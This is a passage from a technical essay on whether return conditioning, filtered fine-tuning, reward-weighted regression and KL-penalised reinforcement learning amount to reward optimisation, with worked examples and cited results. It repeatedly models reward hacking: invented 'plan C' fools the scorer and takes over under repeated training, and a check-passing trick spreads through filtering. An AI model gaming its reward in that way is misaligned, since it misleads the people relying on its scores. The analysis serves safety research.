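| Second | Poor | 90% | 1 with a 10% chance, otherwise 0 | 50% |

In the first example, the safe action never produces a return of exactly 1, so its new probability is 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0. The predictor therefore always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, although the safe action would earn 0.9 every time. This is much worse than plain imitation of the data, which would earn 0.5. Asking for a return of 0.9 would solve the problem, but only someone who already knew about the safe action would know to ask for it.

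In the second example, no request works. The only possible returns are 0 and 1, and a request for 1 gives the good action a probability of

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

The good action is nine times as likely to be rewarded but only one-ninth as common in the data, so the two factors cancel. The average reward is 0.5, below the possible 0.9 but well above the 0.18 from plain imitation.

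Conditioning wrongly treats lucky results as if they were chosen. In every recorded episode that ended with a return of 1, the gamble paid off. The predictor correctly identifies the first action in those episodes, but when somebody takes that action, chance determines the result anew. Many people who became rich overnight bought lottery tickets, but that doesn't make buying one a good plan. The Outcome Pump avoids this problem because it resets the world until the desired outcome occurs, whereas return conditioning selects only the action.

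So although return conditioning falls short of reward maximisation, it isn't necessarily the more cautious method. A request for an extreme return favours gambles, and it ignores how bad the losing outcomes are. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three equally common actions, one of which always earns 1 point. Another also earns 1 point half of the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. After a request for 1 point, the predictor takes the safe action two-thirds of the time and this gamble one-third of the time, for an average of

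(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would not change this, because the predictor has already learned the correct probabilities.

Paster and colleagues also prove which requests can be met reliably. Knowing that an episode met the request must give no extra information about how the world responded to the actions in it. "Took the safe action" passes this test, but "ended with 1 point" fails because it reveals that any gamble paid off.

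Their fix, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar behaviour. One network sorts the episodes into groups, and a second uses the group labels to help predict what the world does next. Training pushes the first network to produce labels that are useless for that prediction but still informative about the actions. In the gambling example, the groups could be the three actions. The program then calculates each group's average return and trains the action predictor on those averages. The bad gamble is now paired with its average return of −2.5, and a request for a return of 1 produces only the safe action.

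In tests with a maximum average return of 1, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, where plain return conditioning scored −0.02. On a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and plain conditioning scored 0.57. Plain conditioning did no better on the puzzle with 5 million recorded frames than with 250,000. ESPER can also win or lose at Connect Four almost perfectly on request, even though its opponent plays partly at random. However, it needs a reasonably good model of how the world behaves, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

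Schmidhuber anticipated the problem in 2019 and proposed requesting an expected reward in random environments, so that a few lucky experiences don't mislead the system. If chance also affects the next state, his proposal relies on dynamic programming to calculate the expected rewards, which brings back part of ordinary reinforcement learning. Requesting the highest expected return is also close to what a planner does when it ranks actions by their expected outcomes.

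### Joining the good parts of different episodes

The other major weakness is difficulty combining the good parts of different episodes, even when chance plays no part. Suppose one recorded episode starts well and ends badly, another starts badly and ends well, and both pass through the same state. A good learner would combine the good start with the good ending, which researchers call stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

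Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example that can be described as a journey. Some recorded travellers start at a house, and none of them earns anything. Half of them walk to a crossroads, where they always take the wrong turn. Other travellers start somewhere else, reach the same crossroads, take the correct turn and earn 1 point. The recordings therefore contain both steps a new traveller needs to get from the house to the prize.

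Plain return conditioning can't use this information, because its labels describe the results of whole episodes and no recorded episode from the house earned 1 point. A request for 1 at the house therefore has no matching data. A request for 0 has matching data, and it sends the traveller to the crossroads half of the time. But the traveller earns nothing on the way, so the request at the crossroads is still 0 and the predictor turns the wrong way.

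A neural network might still stitch by generalising, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task. A small network given only the current state and the requested return did almost as well as dynamic programming when the usual route from the start led towards the useful episodes. It failed when they added episodes that headed the other way, which suggests that it had mostly been following the usual route. The Decision Transformer failed even at the easier version. Its input includes the history, which identified the kind of episode it was in, so it continued that episode in the usual way.

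*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on the other side. A simple network of this kind steered a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, a task that seems to require stitching, and outperformed all the dynamic programming methods in the comparison. However, the network received the location of the goal instead of a return. A location gives much more information about where to go than a return of 1 does, and somebody has to know what the reward is for to supply it.

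Chen and colleagues also report some stitching in a task about finding short paths through a network of 20 points. They trained a model on random walks, and 15.8% of the paths it produced were new combinations of recorded segments. But in this experiment, unlike in their others, they also had the model predict the return at each point and used a formula that strongly favoured predictions of shorter paths. This is close to conditioning on the best available return at every step, the idea behind a later, more general fix.

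### Putting the maximum back

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recovers stitching by dropping the third condition, that the request must fall by exactly the reward received. At every step, the method estimates the highest return that any recorded episode went on to achieve from the current state, and requests that return. The paper proves that in a deterministic world this does at least as well as any consistent request.

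At the crossroads, the best recorded return is 1, so the method conditions on a return of 1 and the traveller turns the right way. At the house, the best recorded return is still 0, and the first move is still a coin flip. The traveller now gets the prize half the time, compared with never under plain conditioning.

A multi-step version solves the rest of the problem by changing the labels before training. It works backwards through each episode and gives each step the label

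new label = max(r + best label recorded from the next state, r + new label of the next step),

where r is the reward for the step. The move from the house to the crossroads earned nothing, but the best label at the crossroads is 1, so the move's new label is 0 + 1 = 1. A request for 1 at the house now has matching data, all of which lead to the crossroads, and the traveller gets the prize every time. Liu and colleagues prove that for episodes of H steps in a deterministic world, H − 1 rounds of relabelling are enough to reach the best policy that the data support, meaning the best one that uses only recorded actions.

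The relabelling rule closely resembles the basic equation of dynamic programming, in which the value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. Liu and colleagues point out that dynamic programming needs the optimal value of the next state, whereas their rule uses the best label from the previous round. They describe the rule as an extension of return conditioning towards dynamic programming. The difference affects how the calculation proceeds, but both methods improve the policy by taking a maximum over outcomes.

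Their experiments with the one-step version also support this. In a medium-sized maze for the four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer scored 0 out of 100, and requesting the best recorded return at each step raised the score to only 3.4. When they added a component that learns the value of each action by dynamic programming, the score rose to 48.4.

The repair for stitching does not correct for luck. In the first gambling example, the best return in the data is 1, so the method would request 1, gamble every time and earn 0.1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that return conditioning can do arbitrarily badly in random environments, and they describe the theoretical problem as open. Somebody could try to combine their maximum with the averages that Paster and colleagues use, but that would mean choosing the action with the best average future return, which dynamic programming already does.

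Even plain return conditioning usually depends on some maximisation outside the predictor, because someone has to choose which return to request. Liu and colleagues tested three requests, set at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from random to expert performance. On one set of recordings of a running robot, the scores fell from 43.1 to 36.8 and then 25.5 as the requests rose. On recordings of a walking robot that included expert behaviour, they rose from 65.1 to 69.2 and then 106.2. The only way to find the best request was to try several and compare the results.

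In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) automate that search. Their predictor is given a requested reward and a requested total safety cost. They found that the actual cost sometimes exceeded the request and sometimes stayed needlessly far below it. Their program therefore tries different pairs of requests in the real environment, looking for the pair that earns the most reward while keeping within the safety limit with high probability. The predictor's weights stay fixed throughout, but the system as a whole optimises reward because the program compares the outcomes of different requests and chooses among them.

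Upside-down reinforcement learning has a similar outer loop. Srivastava and colleagues say that their method doesn't formally maximise expected return. To get high returns, they keep only the best episodes so far, train on those, request returns at or somewhat above their average, and add the resulting episodes to the collection. Repeating this can make up for some of the weakness of a single request. In the second gambling example, a predictor retrained on all of its new episodes and again asked for a return of 1 would take the good action 90% of the time instead of 50%, but in the first example it would keep gambling.

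These results support much of the argument that reliable success requires outcome optimisation. Asking a predictor once for a high return falls short of maximising reward, and where outcomes depend on chance it can do worse than no selection at all. The fix for stitching closes the gap by taking a maximum, but only where outcomes don't depend on chance. As with best-of-n, an ideal predictor can still produce only what its data contain, even after relabelling. Real networks generalise, so this limit rarely holds exactly in practice, and asking for a return far above any in the data gives no assurance about which actions will follow.

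## Training on rewarded outputs

A return-conditioned predictor selects for high-return outputs only when someone requests a high return. Filtered fine-tuning and reward-weighted regression build that selection into the model's weights, so the model produces high-reward outputs without being asked for them. Every training step is still imitation, either of the successes alone or of examples weighted by their reward. But researchers have treated this kind of training as reinforcement learning since the 1990s, and one can show why in a few lines of algebra.

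### From average reward to weighted imitation

Let p(x) be the probability that the original predictor gives to output x, q(x) the probability under a new policy, and r(x) the reward, which must not be negative. The new policy's average reward is

J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x).

The developer has samples from p rather than q, so it helps to multiply and divide by p(x):

J(q) = Σ p(x) · r(x) · [q(x) / p(x)].

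Dividing both sides by J(p), the original predictor's average reward, gives

J(q) / J(p) = Σ w(x) · [q(x) / p(x)], where w(x) = p(x) · r(x) / J(p).

Here w(x) is output x's share of all the reward that the predictor earns. The shares add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the ratios q(x)/p(x). Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 9, the average is 5 and ln 5 = 1.61, but the average of ln 1 and ln 9 is only 1.10. Taking logarithms therefore gives a lower bound:

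ln J(q) ≥ ln J(p) + Σ w(x) · ln[q(x) / p(x)].

Training can change only q(x), so the way to raise the right-hand side is to maximise

Σ p(x) · r(x) · ln q(x).

If r(x) were 1 for every output, this would be plain imitation of the predictor. With other rewards it is imitation weighted by reward. A model that fits the weighted examples perfectly ends up with

q(x) = p(x) · r(x) / J(p),

which is the old probability times the reward, rescaled so that the total is 1.

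*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Dayan and Hinton (1997), who showed that this kind of training never lowers the average return. Peters and Schaal (2007) turned it into reward-weighted regression for robot control, at first only for tasks with immediate rewards.

Filtered fine-tuning is the case where the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Failures drop out of the sum, and each success's new probability is its old probability divided by the overall success rate. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for a return-conditioned predictor when someone requests a return of 1, but a perfectly filtered model has them by default.

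The two methods give different results when rewards are graded. In the first gambling example, requesting a return of 1 always produced the gamble, even though the gamble averages only 0.1 and the equally common safe action earns 0.9. Reward weighting gives the safe action a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the gamble 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the new policy chooses the safe action 90% of the time and earns 0.82 on average. Reward weighting does better because it weights each action by its average reward instead of its chance of earning exactly the requested return.

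### One round is a step

If every output earns some reward, the two sides of the inequality are equal only when q(x) = p(x), before any training. At that point, the gradient of the weighted imitation objective is the average of r(x) · ∇ ln q(x) over the predictor's own outputs, which is exactly the policy gradient. So the first small step of reward-weighted imitation on fresh outputs is a reinforcement learning step.

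After that step, the policy no longer matches the distribution the data came from. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar bound by replacing each ratio u = q(x)/p(x) with 1 + ln u, which is never larger. The replacement is 1.095 for an output that has become 1.1 times as likely, but only 3.3 for one that has become ten times as likely. The bound therefore badly understates the reward from moving far from the data, and a policy that maximises it stays much closer to the data than one that maximises reward.

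In a task with a single choice, one full round of training raises the average reward by exactly the variance of the reward divided by its mean, which follows from a step in the proof by Štrupl and colleagues. For the three invented plans, using the score as the reward, the increase is 0.168 / 1.108 = 0.152, which raises the average score from 1.108 to 1.260. A reward maximiser would choose plan C every time and score 10.

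The developer can also repeat the procedure, drawing fresh outputs from the new model, weighting them and training again. Each round multiplies every output's probability by its reward once more. (After k rounds the factor is r(x) to the power k, which makes the result an exponential tilt by ln r(x) with β = 1/k.)

| Rounds | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
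| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 81.2% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 64.5% | 28.4% | 7.2% | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33.4% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 4.64 | −2.79 |
| 4 | 7.2% | 12.7% | 80.1% | 8.34 | −7.68 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 96.1% | 9.68 | −9.54 |

In every round, the average score rises and the average true value falls. The first fall is less than 0.01, too small to notice in a modest sample. Plan B, the best plan, becomes more common for three rounds before plan C displaces it.

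How fast this happens depends on where the scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score makes the rewards 11, 12 and 20, which are proportionally much closer together. Plan C then has a share of 0.18% after one round and 1.9% after five. A reward maximiser would behave identically on both scales, whereas reward-weighted regression reaches the same result on both but takes many more rounds on the second. We therefore can't tell how much optimisation pressure five rounds of training apply without knowing the rewards.

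A pass/fail filter can behave differently from weighting by score. Suppose the developer keeps every plan that scores at least 2. One round gives 99% plan B and 1% plan C, the same result as the Outcome Pump with that threshold. Every output now passes, so further rounds change nothing. Plan C's extra 8 points have no effect because only passing counts. This is an advantage of filtering over weighting, at least when the score is wrong in the way plan C's is.

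The protection holds only if the bar stays fixed and outcomes are certain. If the developer raises the bar to 10, only plan C survives. The process can also restart if outcomes depend on chance. Suppose 99.9% of a model's attempts are honest and pass an automatic check 60% of the time, while the other 0.1% use a trick that always passes. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of the trick by 1/0.6, so its share of attempts rises to 14% after ten rounds and 68% after fifteen.

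### What many rounds converge to

Štrupl and colleagues proved that the repeated procedure reaches the optimal policy. Dayan and Hinton's result had left open the possibility that the return would keep rising but level off below the maximum. The new proof covers tasks with many steps, where each action's probability is multiplied by the average return that follows it under the current policy and divided by the average return from that state. It has several conditions:

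- Every reward is positive. A developer can arrange this by adding a constant, but has to know the lowest possible reward first.
- The starting policy gives every action a probability above zero.
- The policy can represent any set of probabilities exactly, so there is no neural network with limited capacity.
- Each round uses the true average returns of the current policy, which in practice means plenty of fresh data.

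In tasks with finitely many states and actions, the remaining shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant fraction per round, and the paper includes an example where it shrinks no faster. With continuous actions, it can shrink more slowly. Štrupl and colleagues also tested the update on a small grid of four rooms, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite corner. Across 100 runs from random starting policies, the return rose smoothly to the optimum.

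The theorem is the strongest formal support for the claim that training on rewarded outputs is reward optimisation. Repeated imitation is enough, without the maximum that people added to return conditioning to fix stitching. But the theorem's conditions exclude every language model. With a limited network, Štrupl and colleagues expect at best a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and they leave that case to future work.

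### The same link in language models

Several recent papers restate the connection for language models under different assumptions, and some have titles that overstate their results. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered examples maximises a lower bound on average reward, where the reward is 1 if an example passed the filter. They also note that the bound gets looser as the model's behaviour diverges from that of whoever produced the data.

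Qin and Springenberg give the example of a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, the left lever does so half the time, and the data contain equal numbers of pulls of each. Two-thirds of the successful pulls are of the right lever, so a model trained only on successful pulls chooses it two-thirds of the time. The model's average reward is 5/6, compared with 3/4 in the data and a possible 1. Qin and Springenberg attribute the shortfall to discarding the failures.

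Their remedy is to give each successful example an extra weight, equal to its probability under a recent copy of the model divided by its probability under the source of the data. The model in the lever example then learns to pull right every time, from the same fixed data. The extra weight lets the old examples stand in for ones the current model would have produced, so each update of the copy acts like another round of multiplying by the reward.

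In a test on mathematics, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 curated solutions. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem school competition, the weighted version scored 66.7% and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores were 94.8% and 94.4%. The theory also fits this experiment loosely, because Qin and Springenberg did not have the probabilities of Gemini Flash, the Google model that wrote the solutions, and substituted those of the model they were training.

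The curators in this experiment chose the 1,000 examples for quality and diversity, so the "reward" is for meeting their standards, and the training maximises a bound on the chance of doing so. In that sense all imitation, including training on internet text, is reinforcement learning with a reward for resembling the dataset. The formal statement is correct, but it matters for safety only when the filter tests an outcome; a filter for tidy formatting, for example, doesn't favour plan C.

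The simulated robot tasks are a cleaner test because the filter there selects by return. On recordings from a hopping robot's practice runs, plain imitation scored 18.1 and fine-tuning on the best tenth of the episodes scored 79.0. Adding quality scores and the extra weights raised this to 85.0, so most of the gain over imitation came from one round of filtering. The best reinforcement learning method in the comparison scored 95.0.

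Mukherjee and colleagues keep the graded reward instead of turning it into pass or fail. They simulated conversations in which a model asks clarifying questions before it answers, rated each conversation, and weighted every question by its conversation's rating. They report large gains over training only on the best conversations, and attribute these gains to the information that a threshold discards. This is plausible if the rating is accurate. If it is faulty, weighting by the rating keeps plan C's extra 8 points, which a threshold would discard.

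A variant of their method subtracts the average rating and divides by the spread, which makes training less noisy. Conversations rated below average get a negative weight, so the model learns to avoid them. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that this objective is no longer a strict lower bound on the average reward.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that a standard reinforcement learning method is a kind of filtered fine-tuning, which reverses the argument that filtered fine-tuning is a kind of reinforcement learning. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program marks them. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer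 gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of right answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable.

The reduction requires each answer to be marked either right or wrong at the end, with all its tokens sharing the credit equally. It also drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model and assumes that no token's probability has changed enough to trigger GRPO's limit on such changes. This leaves a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with simpler versions that give all right answers one weight and all wrong answers another.

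| Model and test | GRPO | Right and wrong answers | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, school mathematics | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school mathematics | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |

The methods performed similarly on school mathematics, also for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, training only on right answers was the best method for the smaller model and clearly the worst of these three for the larger one.

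The paper's title overstates this result. The close match is between GRPO and a method that makes wrong answers less likely, which isn't imitation. Filtered fine-tuning in the sense of "train on the successes" is a related method with different results. It also hardly matters to the safety dispute which name is used for two equivalent methods. If GRPO is filtered fine-tuning under these assumptions, then filtered fine-tuning has the same risks as GRPO under them.

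### Learning from failures

On fresh data, whether a method learns from failures is mostly a difference of degree. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so making successes more probable makes failures less probable. For the same reason, the average of ∇ ln q(x) over the model's own outputs is zero, so subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore push the model in the same direction, on average, as rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. The choice does change the noise in the updates, and with it how quickly and steadily a real network learns, which fits the mixed results on Countdown.

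The difference is larger on fixed data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that imitating old successes stops naturally once the model matches the reward-weighted version of the data. But training against old failures can keep improving the objective forever by lowering the probability of a single failure towards zero, and this eventually wrecks the model. Fresh data avoid the problem because the model seldom produces a very rare output again, so training seldom lowers its probability further. The paper's method has a similar effect on old data because it gives a failure less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

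Imitating successes and pushing down failures also differ in where they move probability, which matters for safety. Imitating successes moves it onto outputs that somebody has already produced and tested. Pushing down failures only takes probability away from bad outputs, and the network may move it to outputs nobody has seen. With fixed data, this is almost a difference in kind.

Samineni and colleagues found a small example of a side effect of training that a comparison of average rewards would not reveal. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer during training, although length was not rewarded. This happened both with GRPO and with the simpler method that used right and wrong answers. When the simpler method used only right answers, wrong answers stayed about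 as long as right ones.

### Fresh data and fixed data

If the model fits the data exactly, a single round on fixed data can multiply an output's probability by at most the highest reward divided by the average reward, a limit that can be calculated in advance. For the three plans, that factor is 10 / 1.108, or about 9. If each output's outcome is certain and one output in eight passes a filter, the factor is 8 and the KL divergence from the original predictor is ln 8 = 2.08 nats. Repeated rounds on fresh data can exceed this limit and continue until only the best outputs are left.

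Training on fresh data also solves problems that training on fixed data can't. In the journey example, no recorded traveller from the house reached the prize, but the successful travellers from elsewhere took the correct turn at the crossroads. After one round of filtering, a model that sees only its current location takes that turn too. If it still leaves the house as before, half of its new journeys from there reach the prize, all via the crossroads. No recorded traveller had completed that route from the house. After a second round of filtering, on the new journeys, the model always takes it.

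The difference between filtering once and filtering over many rounds is one of degree, since each round repeats the same operation, but it is very large. Developers also control the number of rounds in a way that they don't control the choice between "imitation" and "reinforcement learning". A developer who filters once and stops has applied a bounded amount of selection.

The limit is less reliable in small samples. Plan C would most likely be absent from 200 draws from the original predictor, and a predictor fitted exactly to those draws would never produce it. But if plan C turned up once, alongside 180 examples of plan A and 19 of plan B, its share after a single round would be 10 / 228, or 4.4%, instead of 0.9%. Getting closer to the reward objective on a fixed dataset can also cause problems. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that weights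 each example by the model's own probability for it, which tightens the bound but concentrates training on fewer and fewer examples. The method averaged 27.8 on mathematics, against 16.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions it scored 29.2, below the model's 31.4 before fine-tuning, and adding a penalty for drifting from the original model raised the score to 42.0.

### Who wrote the outputs

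The remaining difference is whether an expert or the model wrote the answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, treat learning from an expert's answers as a special case of reinforcement learning, using a formula from *On the Generalization of SFT*. The formula sets the reward to 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and 0 for anything else, then divides it by the model's probability of giving the expert's answer. If the model would write that answer once in a million attempts, the reward for the one success is multiplied by a million.

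The algebra is right, but this is a strange reward, because it changes whenever the model does and contains no information about what the answer leads to. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) make a more careful claim in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. They split the reinforcement learning update into a part for successes and a part for failures, and show that imitation replaces the model's own successes with an expert's and drops the failures. They describe the result as a substitute for the original update, not as identical to it.

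Here, who writes the outputs does seem to make a difference of kind, because it determines which outputs are available for selection. A model can't train on its own successes if it has none. In the tests by Samineni and colleagues, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0 on Countdown both before training and after GRPO and each of the two filtered methods. Expert solutions would at least have given it something to imitate. But even a tiny chance of success can be enough. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.09% on the same puzzle and reached 71.4% with GRPO, although part of that gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. An unwanted output that starts as rare as plan C can become more common in the same way if it earns the reward.

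An expert's answers contain plan C only if the expert would write it. Outcomes can still affect how much the model learns from each answer, even though the expert writes them all. Wen and colleagues have the model attempt every question twice, then weight the expert's solution by the share of attempts that failed. On AIME 2024, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.4%, compared with 2.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.3% after GRPO.

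The "expert" in that experiment was a much larger language model, as in the experiment by Qin and Springenberg, where the expert was Gemini Flash. If reinforcement learning shaped the larger model's answers, the smaller model imitates outputs already selected for their reward, even though its own training uses no reward.

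## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update

Repeated rounds of reward-weighted training end with plan C nearly every time, as does ordinary, unrestrained reinforcement learning. Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Under that penalty, the best policy is a reweighted copy of the original predictor, and the formula for the weights has the form of Bayes' rule. Some researchers conclude that this training is really conditioning, which would put it on the safer side of the dispute, but the mathematics, though correct, supports the opposite conclusion equally well.

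### The exact solution

Let p(x) be the original predictor's probability for output x, q(x) the new policy's probability, and r(x) the reward. The penalised objective is

J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · Σ q(x) · ln[q(x) / p(x)].

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the predictor. The objective subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence.

Now define the exponential tilt of the predictor,

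t(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · ln[t(x)/p(x)] + β · ln Z. If we substitute this for r(x) in the objective, the terms in p(x) cancel and leave

J(q) = β · ln Z − β · Σ q(x) · ln[q(x) / t(x)].

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of q from t, which is never negative and is zero only when q and t are the same. Since Z doesn't depend on q, only the tilt maximises the objective. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses the same identity to show that if a network can't represent the tilt, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest divergence from the tilt. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same problem as matching a target distribution.

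For the three invented plans, with the score as the reward, the optimal policies are as follows.

| β | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.84 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 8.89 | −8.58 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.00 | −10.00 |

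The jump between β = 2 and β = 1 is easier to follow in odds. Plan C starts 900 times less likely than plan A, and its 9 extra points multiply its odds relative to A by exp(9/β). That factor is 90 at β = 2, which makes the odds 1 to 10, and 8,103 at β = 1, which makes them 9 to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the β at which two outputs become equally likely, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in initial log-probability. Here that is 9 / ln 900 = 1.32.

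Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilt, because the constant cancels in Z. (In reward-weighted regression, it changed the speed of training.) But doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The effect of a given β also depends on the predictor. Dymetman calculates that if the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, a 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 when the predictor passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 when it passes half the time.

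### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescales. In the tilt, the predictor is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) plays the part of the likelihood. To make this literal, we can invent an event, "this output is optimal", and give it the probability

P(optimal | x) = exp([r(x) − highest reward] / β).

The tilt is then exactly the predictor conditioned on that event. Treating decisions as inference in this way is called "control as inference". In the standard tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) concedes that the exponential may look arbitrary at first, but defends it by pointing to the convenient results it leads to.

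At β = 1, plan C is "optimal" with probability 1, plan B with probability 1 in 2,981 and plan A with probability 1 in 8,103. These probabilities come from putting the scorer's ratings through an exponential, and no observation justifies such large differences between them. If the scorer is wrong about plan C, its mistake enters the update as overwhelming evidence.

Hubinger and colleagues propose a reward that would make the evidence more meaningful. Raters estimate the probability that an output has some property, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies each output's probability by the raters' estimate. Suppose raters give plan A an 80% chance of being good, plan B 90% and plan C 99%. They are still fooled by plan C and rank it highest, but its share rises only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

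With pass/fail rewards, as β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches the predictor conditioned on passing, which is also what one perfect round of filtered fine-tuning produces. Dymetman points out that without any penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. A tiny penalty favours the policy closest to the predictor among these.

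### The case against calling it reinforcement learning

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from the collapse in the last row of the table. If one output has the highest reward, the optimal model under unpenalised reinforcement learning writes only that output. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this. Even if a poem were the best in the world, people would not want a language model that could write only that poem. Korbak and colleagues cite less diverse or less fluent text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as signs of the same collapse.

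They admit that for a task like translation, one might want only the best output. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor.

In their view, a developer has two separate jobs. The first is to choose the target distribution, which says how the model should behave, and the second is to approximate it, by training or by filtering or steering the original model's outputs as it writes. The two jobs can go wrong independently. A developer might closely match a bad target, such as one that gives plan C 87.4%, or choose a good target and then train a model that doesn't match it. This distinction seems to be the most useful part of the paper, whether or not one agrees with its title.

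Korbak and colleagues then argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence penalty. Generative distributional control, which measures the divergence from the target to the model rather than the reverse, works about as well as penalised reinforcement learning, although it isn't equivalent to reward maximisation. They infer that penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

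The inference is premature, because matching a distribution produces good outputs only if the distribution favours them, and in penalised training the reward makes it do so. Switching to the other divergence changes how a limited network approximates the target distribution, but that target can still assign plan C a probability of 87.4%.

The penalty also prevents collapse less well than the argument suggests. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, a common setting is β = 0.001. If two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at that setting makes the higher-reward output more than 10^43 times as likely. It keeps almost nothing of the prior except the ratios between outputs with equal rewards and the zero probabilities. Collapse onto the highest-reward output is then the correct solution to the developer's problem.

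### Reading the equivalence in both directions

Korbak and colleagues concede that one can still describe penalised training as plain reinforcement learning, with the reward

r(x) + β · ln[p(x) / q(x)].

They object that nothing in reinforcement learning motivates this choice of reward, which changes as the policy changes. That is a fair complaint about elegance, but it doesn't make the description false.

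Ordinary conditioning is also a form of penalised reward maximisation. If the reward is β · ln P(E | x) for some event E, the tilt multiplies p(x) by P(E | x), which gives the predictor conditioned on E. For example, when a chess predictor is conditioned on both players being grandmasters, its distribution over moves is the exact solution to a penalised reward problem in which a move gets a higher reward the more strongly it suggests grandmasters. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that penalised reinforcement learning is only conditioning and not reward maximisation.

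Every policy q that uses only outputs available to the predictor p is the tilt of p for some reward, namely β · ln[q(x)/p(x)]. This includes a harmless imitation of a kind person. Because safe and dangerous policies both fit this description, the equation alone supports neither side of the dispute.

Three kinds of fact could decide between the two interpretations. The first is what the reward measures and how heavily it is weighted, as the raters' example showed. The second is how trained models differ from the tilt when they fail to reach it, since a model might err towards the original predictor or towards whatever scores highest. The third and most important is how models behave in situations that training did not cover, which the equation does not describe because it only gives probabilities on given prompts. In those situations, one model might continue to predict a certain kind of author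 while another looks for whatever would earn reward.

### What training actually reaches

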